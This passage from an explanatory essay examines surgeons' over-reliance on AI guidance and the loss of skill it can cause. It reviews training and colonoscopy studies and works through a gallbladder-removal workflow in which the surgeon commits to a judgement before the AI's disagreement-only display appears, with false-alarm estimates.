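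The traffic light is promising because it can direct a doctor's attention to the cases that need it. But planted errors are probably easier for other models to catch than real ones. As with ensembles, surgical models trained on similar videos could make the same mistake and show a green light for it.

Advice that arrives during the work leaves even less room for independent judgement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that appeared while doctors were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses, and reports a signal of over-reliance in its discussion. An overlay visible throughout an operation raises the same concern.

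### Does skill last when the help stops?

Surgeons can judge before seeing a suggestion only if they have learned to judge without the AI. Velicki and colleagues worry that trainees who get continuous step-by-step prompts may complete a procedure without building a lasting mental model of the anatomy. In the researchers' view, the critical test is whether trainees still perform well when the guidance is gone.

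In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants*, Nelson, Kas and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this test. They presented it at a medical robotics conference, but participants used a mouse and keyboard, not a robot console. Twenty-four novices learned to steer a simulated keyhole camera until a target was in full view. This is hard because the camera's view is angled at 45 degrees, and turning the camera changes which way is up on the screen.

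Eight participants had no help, and eight had a "passive" assistant that showed the instrument and the target from across the room. The last eight had an "active" assistant that showed how to move the mouse and which keys to press, so they could in theory finish without looking at the camera picture. The simulated assistants sometimes misjudged the target's angle. After four weekly training sessions, everyone did a fifth session without help.

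The passive group kept its skill and may have improved. The active group did slightly worse than in its last training session, but the drop was not statistically significant. In the final session, the active group moved the camera 2.75 times the ideal distance on average, significantly farther than the passive group's 1.57 times. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had trained alone.

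Nelson and colleagues conclude that participants did not come to rely significantly on the assistants, but with eight people per group, the study could have detected only a very large loss of skill. The difference between the two assistants is more useful, if it holds up in their planned larger study, because it suggests that trainees learn more from a display that helps them understand the scene than from one that gives them the next movement.

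Experienced doctors may lose skill too. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) reports a study in which experienced doctors became worse at finding colon cancer on their own after using AI to look for it. Velicki and colleagues say nobody has established such a loss in heart surgery. They recommend measuring surgeons' unaided performance directly and using simulations in which the AI gives wrong prompts or disagrees with what the surgeon finds.

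### One gallbladder operation

These ideas could work together in a robot-assisted gallbladder removal. In this example, inflammation has pulled the main bile duct up against the gallbladder, so it looks like the cystic duct, which is the one to cut. The surgeon clears away fat and fibrous tissue with the overlay off. The model runs in the background, and the screen shows only warnings about image quality, such as smoke or a dirty lens.

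The surgeon then asks for the clip applier. They must wait while the assistant changes the instrument on the robotic arm, so requesting a judgement at this point adds little delay. The surgeon takes about ten seconds to touch the tube with another instrument, say "cystic duct", and state that all three safety criteria are met.

The AI's output appears only now. The model has labelled the same tube as the main bile duct, and the display marks only that disagreement. The surgeon then takes a second look, which should not depend on either opinion. Turning the gallbladder over to see the tube from behind might take two minutes. If doubt remains, the surgeon can ask a colleague or take an X-ray of the bile ducts with injected dye, which might take 15 minutes. The surgeon does not place a clip until the doubt is resolved.

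The AI's output should be used only to delay the cut, never to approve it. If the surgeon says the criteria are not met but the model classifies them as met, the display should stay blank, because showing the output could only encourage a premature cut. Agreement between the surgeon and the model should not count as confirmation either, since both may have made the same mistake.

| Step | Evidence from surgery |
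|---|---|
| Dissect with the overlay off | Ordinary practice; a pedal-controlled overlay has worked in a few pituitary operations |
| Judge before seeing the AI's output | Used in experiments on pituitary images and video, but not compared there with seeing the output first |
| See the AI's assessment of the anatomy | A trial in keyhole gallbladder surgery has no results yet |
| See only the disagreements | Not tested |
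| Take a second look because the AI disagrees | The checks are established, but using AI to trigger them is not tested |
| Injure fewer bile ducts as a result | Not tested |

Whether the sequence is practical depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose the surgeon has picked the wrong tube in five of 1,000 operations, and the model makes the same mistake in two of those. The display then reveals three dangerous errors. If the model wrongly flags the surgeon's choice in 10% of the other 995 operations, surgeons get about 100 false alarms, or 33 for every useful one. At two minutes each, the second looks add an average of only 12 seconds per operation, so the greater danger is that surgeons learn to dismiss the alarms.

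Current models would do much worse. By the earlier rough estimate, DeepCVS would get all three safety criteria right only 36% of the time. If even half of its mistakes caused false alarms, surgeons would get more than 300 of them alongside the same three useful alarms, and few would keep taking a second look.

### Would surgeons bypass the pause?

People dislike mental effort and avoid it where they can. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analysis of more than 100 studies that found this across many kinds of task and participant. Buçinca and colleagues expected users to resist systems that force them to think. A surgeon who finds the pause annoying could say "cystic duct, criteria met" without looking, or ask the hospital to turn the feature off.

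The usual reply is to pause only where it matters most, which in surgery means before steps that nobody can undo. Gallbladder removal has two obvious ones, cutting the cystic duct and cutting the cystic artery. Two 15-second pauses would take less than 1% of an hour-long operation. Surgeons already aim to confirm the safety criteria before these cuts, so during each pause they would only be stating a judgement they should be making anyway.

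This addresses the complaint about time better than the worry about habit. A surgeon who removes 200 gallbladders a year would face 400 pauses and would nearly always be right. Hospitals could check whether the pause had become a formality by measuring how long surgeons take to answer and comparing their answers with the recordings. On a robot, software could block the clip applier until the surgeon responds, but that would be dangerous if an artery were bleeding, so the surgeon would need a quick way to skip the pause.

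Pausing only at irreversible steps also doesn't cover injuries that happen between them. In the EUREKA recordings, surgeons injured a ureter or the pancreas within seconds during dissection, not at a planned cut. An overlay hidden until the next pause would have appeared too late.
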